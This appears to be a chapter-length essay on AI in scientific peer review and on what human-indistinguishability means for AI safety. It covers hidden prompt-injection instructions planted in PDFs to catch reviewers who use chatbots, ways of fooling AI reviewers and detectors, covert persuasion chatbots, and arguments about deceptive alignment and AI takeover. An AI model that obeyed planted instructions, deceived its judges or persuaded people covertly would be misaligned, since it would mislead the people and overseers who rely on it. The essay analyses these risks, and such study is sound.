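*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favor of AI reviewers. Its human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to give authors detailed feedback before the authors submit a paper to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. These reviews are therefore a much stronger comparison than ordinary unpaid reviews.

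The sample contained 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times. The custom-prompt reviews won 132 of 134 comparisons, and the other two were undecided.

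The AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style or compared only reviews of similar length (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*), which suggests that GPT-5.5 was not simply favoring AI writing. GPT-5.5 first judged the reviews without seeing the manuscripts. When it also had the manuscripts, it still preferred the AI's review in at least 132 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

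Three former journal editors also compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that AI had written any of them, and chose the AI's review in 26 of 30 judgments. This is useful support, but the sample is small because the 30 judgments cover only ten pairs and so are not independent. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge how thorough and helpful a review seemed, but not always whether its criticisms were right.

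A separate check tested the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) found a claim to be wrong in the AI reviews written without web search, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that almost all the papers were quantitative, that a language model generated the areas on which the reviews were compared, and that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' topics. The choice of areas can't explain much of the result, because GPT-5.5 also ranked each pair overall and almost always preferred the AI review. The other two objections are good reasons not to assume that the result applies to fields such as history or literary studies.

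A larger limitation is that King and Worthington measured how good the reviews were as feedback, not how well the reviewers separated sound papers from unsound ones. A reviewer could give excellent advice and still miss an overlap between training and test data. The low error rate shows that the AI made few false criticisms, but not how many real flaws it missed. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the feedback improved the papers or what editors would have decided. Turner concludes that AI can take over much of the work of helping authors, but that an accountable person should decide what to publish.

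Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington mention two. In one, based on 119 papers sent to *BMJ Open*, ChatGPT's comments were less detailed and less varied than those of the human reviewers. In the other, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. CMU found that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This is better than it sounds, because if GPT-5.2 were exactly as good as each of three human reviewers, it would come first on only a quarter of papers, not counting ties.

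### What several AI reviewers miss together

Journals usually ask for more than one review because different people notice different problems, but this works less well with AI reviewers. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. Combined, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named.

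Some of those weaknesses may not have been real. But if about 16% of human reviewers' criticisms are wrong, as in King and Worthington's check, and the models left out every wrong one, at least half of the weaknesses the models missed would still be real. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies cover different fields. The models may also have found problems that the human reviewers missed, but they got no credit for those.

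The eight models' combined ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. One likely reason the equivalent number of reviewers is so low is that models make similar mistakes. Castellacci and colleagues cite research in which the errors of leading models from four companies correlated above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. When Wei's models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones, so an editor who saw them agree might trust the ratings more without having better reason to.

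Wei and colleagues also had nine AI systems make the final decision on each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the human reviews. Part of that difference is expected, because the conference had based its decisions on the human reviews. The difference shows that a conference's decisions would change if AI reviews replaced human ones, but not that they would get worse.

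Even a single model can give the same paper different scores in different reviews. In a University of Auckland study that Voss reports, the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten repeated reviews for only 56.5% of papers. But ten identical scores is a strict standard. If every review had the same independent chance of producing a paper's usual score, a rate of 56.5% would imply a chance of about 94%. The scores probably changed mostly on borderline papers, where changes matter most, but inconsistency seems a smaller problem than the weaknesses that all the models miss.

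### When authors try to get a good score

Authors can also deliberately mislead AI reviewers, as Ananya (2026) reported for Science News in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, manipulated papers and raised their average AI rating from about 5.3 to 8.0 out of 10. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had an AI system write papers about experiments that never took place. AI reviewers often scored these papers high enough for acceptance, sometimes even after raising concerns about their integrity.

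Jiang's experiment comes close to the measurement Kamitani and Shirakawa ask for, since every paper was unsound and the researchers counted how many passed. King and Worthington's results don't show whether newer reviewers are harder to fool, because authors who used rapidPeer wanted advice and had no reason to deceive its reviewers. A favorable review would not have gotten their papers published.

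That would change under one of King and Worthington's proposals. As Turner describes it, a journal would publish an official prompt for AI reviews, and authors would submit the resulting review with their paper, along with a letter about any remaining disagreements. An author who revises until the official prompt produces a favorable review may have fixed real flaws or may only have tailored the paper to the prompt. The plan also lets the editor get a second AI review with a secret prompt, which should catch such tailoring but not flaws that both AI reviews tend to miss.

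## How conferences and journals check who did the work

In 2026, several large machine learning conferences rejected papers because of how authors or reviewers had used AI, regardless of the quality of the work. Some relied on a detector, while others set traps or looked for careless mistakes. One journal editor asked authors to explain their papers.

### Rejecting papers with a detector

The position-paper track of NeurIPS publishes arguments about the field. In 2026, its rules required people to write the papers themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. To check this, NeurIPS (2026) ran the submissions through Pangram, which splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI text. A window is classed as AI-generated if that probability is above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of its windows classed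 this way. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. Papers with that score may still include human sentences, because a window can contain both AI and human text.

The organizers also checked whether Pangram was mistaking ordinary academic arguments for AI text. They ran it on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems. These papers resemble position papers and predate ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or more. Because the sample was small, the true false-positive rate could still be about 2%. But Nakajima and Mizuno tested the same version of Pangram on 5,000 human abstracts and put the upper limit at 0.11%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about one of 969 human papers. People may have started to write more like AI since 2022, but only 1% of FAccT's 2025 papers scored 50% or more, so this is unlikely to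 explain much of the 28%.

The organizers then worried that a few AI sentences could make a whole 300-word window count as AI-generated. They cut the windows to about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Part of this fall comes from mixed papers, whose human passages no longer share a window with AI passages. But Pangram also misses more AI text in shorter windows. Ten ChatGPT-written papers all scored 100% with the default windows, and only seven reached 90% with the smaller ones. If AI had entirely written all the papers in the 42.7%, this loss of sensitivity would have lowered the share to about 30%. The further fall to 12.7% suggests that many papers were mixed, though ten test papers give only a rough estimate.

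The organizers based their decisions on the smaller windows:

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone and at least one scored this high | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
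| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence of how they wrote it | 123 |

Authors normally could not appeal the decisions on the 178 papers in the first three rows. The rule in the second row is the hardest to defend, because an author could lose a paper over something a coauthor had submitted separately. The rule in the third row at least rewards honesty, since authors who scored 60% and had disclosed their use of AI stayed in the competition.

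The validation is weakest on permitted editing. The organizers had GPT-5.5 edit passages from ten FAccT papers, and Pangram flagged none of the proofread or lightly copy-edited ones. But with zero flagged out of ten, the true rate could still be about a quarter. In the study by Karr and colleagues, a slightly older version of Pangram flagged 80% of the AI-improved abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Those edits went further than copy-editing, so both results can be right. But an author who thinks of a rewrite as polishing could easily still be rejected for it.

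The organizers also tested Pangram only on text from OpenAI's models. Nakajima and Mizuno found that the share of AI rewrites Pangram missed varied greatly between models, and they recommend retesting detectors whenever a new model comes out. Authors can also hide their use of AI. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through Undetectable AI, a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, and fewer than 4% were still flagged. They didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts were still accurate. Detectors therefore mainly catch people who don't try to hide their use of AI, including some who thought they were following the rules.

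Even a perfect detector of AI text shows only where the words came from. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, argues that outside settings such as teaching, we usually care more about who had the ideas than who wrote the words. Suppose 40% of submissions come from authors who do their own thinking and writing, 40% from authors who leave most of the thinking and writing to AI, and 20% from authors who have their own ideas and let AI write them up. The detector Pangram flags nearly all the papers in the last two groups and almost none in the first. The chance that a flagged paper's author left the thinking to AI is about 40/(40 + 20), or two in three.

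If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, the organizer should reject a flagged paper only when the chance that it is unacceptable is above two in three. In the example, the chance is exactly two in three. If 25% of authors used AI only to write up their own ideas, and 35% used none, the chance would fall to 62%, and a flag alone would not justify rejection.

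The NeurIPS organizers avoided this problem by banning AI-written papers even when the ideas are the authors' own. They argued that reviewers can't tell whether such authors checked every line, so reviewers have to do the checking themselves. Under that rule, a high score is good evidence of a violation, though much weaker evidence that the authors didn't think for themselves. Jessica also doubts that discouraging AI writing currently harms science as much as reviewing large numbers of questionable AI papers does.

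### Hidden instructions for chatbots

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) checked whether its 2026 reviewers had broken its rules on language models, and it did so without a style detector. Reviewers worked under one of two policies, one of which banned language models entirely. Nobody who strongly preferred the other policy had to work under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers under the ban used a model, in 795 reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author who was reviewing in exchange for the paper's own review had broken the ban. The rejections also applied to coauthors, who may not have known about the violation.

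For each submission, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer, the phrases would usually appear in the review.

The big advantage of this method is that the organizers supply the randomness themselves. A detector's false-positive rate depends on how people write, so someone has to estimate it from samples of human text. With random phrases, the reviewer's style hardly matters. Even if a human review happened to contain ten phrases from the dictionary, the chance that they included the right two would be

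(10/170,000) × (9/169,999) ≈ 1 in 320 million.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged at least one review under the ban. A person also read every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

The method misses many cases. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but reviewers could remove the instruction or reword the chatbot's answer, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. The 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, are therefore a minimum.

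NeurIPS hid similar instructions in its 2026 papers, and some reviewers objected. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. He also argued that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust peer review depends on. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. ICML's calculation would not apply if every paper used the same phrases, because a human reviewer might easily write one of the reported examples, "The claims of the paper." Nihar Shah, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who led ICML's effort, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

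### Acting on careless mistakes

ICLR used detectors only to flag reviews for people to check. ICLR (2026) reports that it ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and alerted the area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a paper, if both labeled a review entirely AI-generated. The area chair then considered the alert when judging the review's quality. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives but misses more AI-generated reviews.

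Complaints from authors offer a rough check on Pangram, one such detector. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) searched almost 160,000 author comments on ICLR submissions and found 58 accusations that a reviewer had used AI to write the review. Pangram had labeled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and only two fully human. This agreement is weaker evidence if some authors had run the review through Pangram before complaining. It also doesn't show how many AI-written reviews went unnoticed.

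ICLR promised to act on papers only when it had concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Its software checked each reference against bibliographic databases, but it also flagged references to real papers, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. So at least three people looked at each flagged submission. ICLR rejected those confirmed to contain invented references and let authors appeal.

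The preprint server arXiv also acts on careless mistakes. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the threshold for a penalty as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation," according to CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make changes. arXiv bans the authors for one year and afterwards lets them post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted, Research Information reports. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

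These rules mostly don't set a limit on how much AI help is allowed. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, explained that authors are responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Authors are therefore at fault for an invented reference even if a chatbot made it up. But the rules catch only careless authors, because someone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references with software can still submit a paper they don't understand.

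### Asking the authors

An editor can get much better evidence by talking to the authors. Schnell extends the formula for the best judge's error to cover this. The total variation distance (TV) between two kinds of respondent now depends on the questions, so the editor should look for the line of questioning that makes it largest. With equal numbers of both kinds and a fixed number of questions,

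lowest possible error = (1 − largest TV)/2.

Suppose an editor wants to separate real authors from pretenders who submitted AI-written papers they don't understand. Every paper contains an experiment and a proof. Half of the real authors worked on the experiment and half on the proof. They answer detailed questions correctly 90% of the time about their own part and 30% of the time about their coauthor's. Pretenders answer correctly 20% of the time about either part, and are equally likely to claim either as their own.

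The editor may ask two questions, and the first is which part of the paper the respondent worked on. If the second is always about the experiment, real authors answer it correctly 60% of the time and pretenders 20%. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.4, so even the best editor is wrong 30% of the time. If the second question is instead about the part the respondent named, real authors answer correctly 90% of the time and pretenders still 20%, so TV rises to 0.7 and the error falls to 15%. The first answer is not evidence by itself, but it helps the editor choose a better second question.

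Shah tried this in August 2026 at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal he helps edit, and described the results in a blog post, "Asking Authors About Their Own Papers." According to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, he picked ten papers that TMLR was about to reject without review and invited their authors to a conversation. One paper's authors withdrew it, one author was too busy and one didn't turn up.

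One of the seven authors he interviewed answered every question. Three could explain the general idea but had trouble with the technical details. The other three, who had each written their paper alone, failed basic questions. Two of them seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and one couldn't find support in the paper for several results claimed in the abstract. Two of the three later sent written answers to the basic questions they had failed, and Pangram scored both messages as 100% AI.

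The interviews are strong evidence that some people submit papers they don't understand. Because Shah chose informally from papers already headed for rejection, the interviews don't show how common this is, or how often someone who wrote a good paper would fail one. Even the author who answered every question admitted to a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions. TMLR rejected that paper too, but allowed the author to resubmit a corrected version. An interview can therefore show that an author understands a paper without showing that the paper is correct.

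Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on the trial's eight papers, or about three hours each, even though he used a language model to help him understand them. At that rate, interviewing authors about all 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 would take roughly 50,000 to 60,000 hours.

TMLR has also introduced measures that don't require finding out who wrote a paper. Someone who submits only single-author papers may now submit at most two a year. The limit rises with the number of coauthors, up to nine a year for someone whose papers all have nine authors. Active reviewers and editors may submit twice as many. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* also require a paper to communicate its findings clearly to its intended audience, so an editor can reject a confusing AI-written paper without proving that an AI wrote it.

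### An automated exam

Shah and three colleagues have also tried to replace the interview with an exam that a language model writes (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026, *greCAPTCHA*). They call it greCAPTCHA, after the GRE admissions test and the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. An author uploads a paper and explains what they contributed, and GPT-5.6 Sol writes questions about those parts. Some questions are about the unstated reason behind a choice, the meaning of a background concept, or a situation in which the method would fail. The exam also includes multiple-choice questions about what the paper reports. The author answers under supervision, and a program grades the answers.

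The researchers tested it on 31 people, mostly doctoral students. Each took one exam on their own paper and another on an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before, with 15 minutes for eight questions. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. The AUROC for telling the two kinds of exam apart by their scores was 0.90. It rose to 0.93 without the multiple-choice questions, which participants could often answer by searching the PDF.

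Payan and colleagues put the exam's lowest false-positive rate, meaning the share of real authors who would be misclassified as non-authors, at around 20%. With 31 participants, that is about six people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 36%. The rate may also be higher in practice, because a conference would have to set the passing score before seeing the results. Even at 20%, about 4,000 of 20,000 real authors would fail. Payan and colleagues point out that expert reviewers disagree a quarter to a third of the time about which of two papers is better. This comparison makes the exam look better than it is, because failing the exam could lead to an accusation of misconduct, while a low review score usually doesn't.

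The exam tests whether someone understands a paper, not whether they wrote it. Payan and colleagues say it measures the "capacity to verify," the knowledge and reasoning a person needs to assess their part of a paper critically. Someone could let an AI write a paper, study it carefully and pass. One participant who had spent five minutes preparing scored 50.6 on the unfamiliar paper and 53.1 on their own. Another had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper and scored only 1.3. But participants didn't know the exact purpose of the exam and had little reason to study, unlike someone whose publication depends on passing. An editor might be satisfied with an author who has learned enough to check the paper, but passing doesn't show that the author checked it or that the data are real.

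The researchers also conclude that the exam measures more than knowledge of the field, because participants did not score significantly better on unfamiliar papers from their own field. This evidence is weak because it compares only 16 people with 15. Payan and colleagues reply that the same sample was large enough to show a difference in scores between participants' own papers and unfamiliar ones. But that difference was large, and each person took both exams, which makes it much easier to detect.

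Some real authors are more likely to fail than others. The three participants who scored lower on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one were all junior researchers. Another three got questions about their own paper that only a coauthor could answer. The editor in the example avoided this problem by asking about the right part. The time limit is hard on slow typists, and participants also worried about people with disabilities and people whose first language isn't English. In three cases, participants ran out of time on their own paper, and they scored 10.4 on average. Many also found the grading too rigid. One protested when their explanation of something they had invented was rejected.

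More time and clearer instructions would probably help, and Payan and colleagues suggest letting authors skip a few questions about parts they didn't work on. They also write that nobody should treat a failed exam as proof of a violation. greCAPTCHA writes all its questions in advance, so it can't follow up on a vague answer as Shah did. Seven participants wanted that kind of exchange.

### Watermarks and marking laws

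The developer of a language model can also make its text easier to recognize. A watermark changes the AI's distribution, as Schnell explains, and so can increase its distance from human writing. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model sorts its vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before it picks each word, then favors green words. The lists depend on the preceding word and sometimes also on a secret key. If each list contains half the vocabulary, a human text of 200 words will have about 100 green ones. If someone with the key counts 140, the chance of that without a watermark is less than one in a hundred million.

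Paraphrasing weakens a watermark. If a paraphrase leaves the watermark in only a quarter of those 200 words, the expected number of green words falls from 140 to 110, which a human text reaches about 9% of the time. Watermarking also requires the developer's cooperation, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. ICML's hidden phrases avoided this problem because they worked like a watermark but were added by the conference. A watermark shows only that a model produced the words, so a text that an author wrote and a model polished could also carry one.

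Some governments now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can recognize them, as far as technically feasible. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. Publishers of some AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also tell readers that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

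Such laws will help journals only a little. Copying a text into a new document removes the metadata, and the European exemption for editing covers many of the cases authors and editors argue about.

### Records of how the work was done

A provenance record provides evidence beyond the finished paper. For example, writing software could save each draft with the time and add a digital signature, which would no longer match if anyone changed the record. But Schnell points out that a valid signature doesn't prove that the record is true or complete. If an author reads a paragraph from a chatbot on their phone and types it into the document, the software records a person typing.

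NeurIPS asked for a simpler, unsigned record for the 123 papers with scores between 80% and 90%. Authors had 13 days to provide a version history showing the paper before and after AI edited it, and to explain why the edits added no new substance and how people had checked the result. The track's AI policy had required them only to declare how they used AI, so an author who worked offline and overwrote old drafts may have had little to show. The organizers were willing to consider other evidence and expect such records to become standard.

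A missing record of how the work was done is stronger evidence against an author when more honest authors have such records. Suppose 60% of honest authors and 20% of dishonest ones can show a convincing record. A missing record is then twice as likely from a dishonest author (80% against 40%), which is weak evidence. If 95% of honest authors could show one, a missing record would be 16 times as likely from a dishonest author (80% against 5%). But dishonest authors would adapt too, for example by having an AI agent write the paper in many small steps and save each one. If 80% of them could produce a convincing record this way, a missing one would be only four times as likely from a dishonest author (20% against 5%), and most dishonest authors would pass the check.

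## What the score says about risk and oversight

If judges can't tell an AI from a person, the AI may be able to deceive people by posing as one. The same result can seem reassuring, because an AI that works exactly as a careful engineer would should be no more dangerous than that engineer. Both arguments are partly right, but each depends on much that the score doesn't measure.

### Deception

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites a study in which people mistook OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. These results depend heavily on the test. When Jones and Bergen's judges had to choose between GPT-4o and a real person, they picked GPT-4o as the human only 21% of the time.

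The 77% and the 80% also measure only how people judged the AI's output, not how they judged the human's. If people accept 80% of real recordings too, they can't tell the clones from the real speaker at all. If they accept 99% of real recordings, their sensitivity (d′) is about 1.5, which would let them be right 77% of the time if they favored neither answer. The difference doesn't matter to a fraudster, because four in five clones pass in both cases.

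The score also leaves out how many messages a fraudster can send and what they cost. Suppose someone writes 100 fraudulent messages a day by hand and 1% of the recipients send money, which makes one victim a day. An AI that is worse at passing for human might write 10,000 messages a day. If people recognize these more easily and only 0.1% send money, there are still ten victims a day. ASIS's *2026 international safety report* quotes the Safety Report as saying that many tools for making harmful content are free or cheap, require no technical expertise, and let their users stay anonymous.

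Some content does harm even when everyone knows it is synthetic. The Safety Report gives child sexual abuse material as an example. Other harms depend on deception. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions state-linked actors who used AI to build false identities and get IT jobs at Western companies. Employers who could recognize AI-made applications would have a better chance of stopping them.

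### Persuasion without a disguise

An AI can change people's minds without passing as a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. The AI was therefore less persuasive when people took it for a human, at least on topics that few people feel strongly about.

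People also changed their views on elections when they knew they were talking to an AI, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and both steps affect a campaign's cost per changed vote.

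The abilities that make an AI persuasive can even reveal that it is an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that AI out-persuaded experts mainly by supplying more information. Coached humans did as well as an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An AI that slowed down and wrote less to pass as human would therefore lose its advantage.

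Most of the effect also faded. Right after the conversations, AI had moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points and human persuaders by 7.3. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, 1.9 points of the AI's effect and 0.4 of the humans' remained, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people gradually without their noticing. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point (0.034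 standard deviations), and the single open conversation moved it by the equivalent of 21 (0.36 standard deviations).

The covert chatbot hid its purpose but not the fact that it was an AI. It had to wait for the topic to come up, which probably gave it much less time to argue. So the experiment shows that this kind of covert campaign is weak, but it doesn't show that hiding a persuasive purpose weakens an argument.

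*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tests disclosure more directly, on 60 British policy issues. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its estimated effect on all 60 issues, by at least two points, while a label made little difference. The study used issues on which AI had previously been especially persuasive, so disclosure might matter less elsewhere. The Safety Report likewise concludes that labeling content as AI-generated has not proven effective against manipulation. Readers who correctly identify the source of a text can still be manipulated by it.

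It is unclear how much of this persuasion happens outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of it in the real world, although every campaign has access to the technology. That is a good reason not to forecast an election from the results of a single conversation. But election results would hardly show the effects if they shrink from about 13 points to two within months and most people never talk to a campaign's chatbot.

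Indistinguishability would make a poor threshold for dangerous AI because it would miss a persuasive chatbot that openly calls itself an AI and catch a harmless one that is good at small talk. The European Union's AI Act uses something like this threshold for a narrower purpose, to decide when companies must disclose an AI rather than whether they can release it. Companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person.

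### Why indistinguishable work might be safe

The reassuring argument has a precise core, which comes from the total variation distance (TV), the number that fixes the best possible judge's error. Let E be any set of outputs, such as all the reports that would lead a builder to put up an unsafe bridge. The AI's probability of producing a report in E exceeds the human's by

A(E) − H(E) = Σ (A(x) − H(x)), over all x in E.

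This sum is largest when E contains exactly the reports that the AI produces more often than the human, and then it equals TV. So for every possible E,

A(E) ≤ H(E) + TV.

In the earlier example with caveats, the AI writes two or three caveats in 70% of its reports, and the experts do so in 30% of theirs. The difference of 0.4 equals the TV, which is the largest difference between the AI's and the experts' probabilities for any event.

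If an engineer makes a fatal mistake in one report out of 1,000 and TV is 0.002, the AI makes a fatal mistake in at most three reports out of 1,000. The guarantee is much less useful for rarer disasters. If the engineer makes a fatal mistake in one report out of a million, an AI with the same TV could still make one about every 500 reports. To guarantee that the AI makes a fatal mistake in at most two reports out of a million, we would need a TV of at most 0.000001. The best judge of a single report would then be right 50.00005% of the time. Researchers who only counted how many labels were correct would need about six trillion labels to detect a difference that small.

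Nobody knows TV for real reports. A test can at most show that certain judges have an advantage no greater than some tolerance ε. The safety argument still holds if one of those judges can recognize every dangerous report. If that judge labeled exactly the dangerous reports "AI", its advantage would be A(E) − H(E), so this difference can't exceed ε.

Real judges miss some dangers and see others that aren't there. Suppose a judge recognizes a share s of faulty reports and wrongly suspects a share f of sound ones, whichever source wrote them. If the judge labels every suspicious report "AI", its advantage is (s − f) times the difference in fault rates, so

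A(E) − H(E) ≤ ε/(s − f).

With ε at 0.01, the two sources' fault rates can differ by at most one percentage point if the judge recognizes every fault and raises no false alarms. If the judge recognizes 30% of faults and wrongly suspects 10% of sound reports, the rates can differ by up to five points. If the judge can't recognize faults at all, the rates can differ by any amount, even if the two sources look identical to that judge.

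The guarantee also covers only the kinds of task in the test, and it applies to each report separately. An AI with the same fault rate as an engineer will produce far more faulty reports if it writes a thousand times as many. The guarantee also depends on the engineer being safe. Someone who is trustworthy when writing reports might not be if they controlled a power grid, and a perfect imitation would share that weakness.

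### Christiano's mimicry game

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned the argument into a way to train AI in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a post on the website Arbital. His method adds a cooperative person to Goodfellow's generative adversarial networks. The players are a person called Hugh and two AI systems called Arthur and Eva. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing an explanation, and Eva guesses who did which. Arthur tries only to pass as Hugh. Hugh must complete the task, but otherwise he tries to pass as Arthur, so he looks for a way of doing it that Arthur can copy.

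Christiano considers this safer than rewarding Arthur for results because nothing in the game rewards an AI for changing the outside world. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid it. The system can also reject any action that Eva thinks came from Arthur.

The training makes Arthur safer but less capable, because Arthur learns only what both players can do in the same way. In Christiano's example, if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the training can't teach Arthur to move at all.

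A judge can also push the AI toward the wrong features. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to do so. Eva, the judge, may learn that whoever collects a star is human. The AI then chases stars and scores few points, although it could have scored as well as the human. Christiano's solution is to have the human stop collecting stars and to retrain Eva. This is the training version of the problem Lopez-Paz and Oquab had with checkerboard patterns, where the clue that best separates the sources has little to do with the quality of the work.

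Christiano thinks imitation doesn't have to limit AI to human ability, because the expert demonstrating the task can use AI too. But then the reference set includes AI-assisted work, and the AI's safety depends on how safely the expert and their tools work together.

The argument becomes stronger if the judge is at least as capable as the imitator and can inspect its internal workings. If the person being imitated accepts correction and would never seize control of the laboratory, an imitator that planned to seize control would differ from that person. A judge that sees the plan should be able to notice the difference, since recognizing a bad plan is arguably no harder than inventing one. A judge that sees only finished work may have no sign of a plan until the imitator acts on it. However, nobody has a judge with the capability and access this argument requires, and it would have to work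 in situations that never came up in training.

### Cohen and Hutter's defense of imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue more narrowly that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a person. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, and so away from this outcome.

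Most of the paper answers six objections. In several, part of the imitator develops goals of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, argued that good prediction requires deciding what to think about. The part that makes those decisions would have the goal of predicting well, and it could pursue almost any goal better if it first took over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected a calculation inside a computer. The simplest explanation of its experience is that they have no other effects, so it would have no reason to consider a takeover.

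Yudkowsky also argued that an AI that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, which would see the advantages of control. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan is harmless until something carries it out. A planner inside the imitator might work out which emails would get a factory to build computers, but it would only write the plan to memory, and no one would send the emails.

The objection most relevant to testing is that an AI might behave well in training to avoid changes to its goals and then act differently in use. Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility, known as deceptive alignment, in 2019. Such an AI would pass every test before its release. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part of the network planning the deception would do nothing during training except approve the output of the part that does the imitating, so training would tend to put the planning part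 to better use. They acknowledge that this is "not a knockdown argument".

The remaining objections concern what the imitator might learn from its data:

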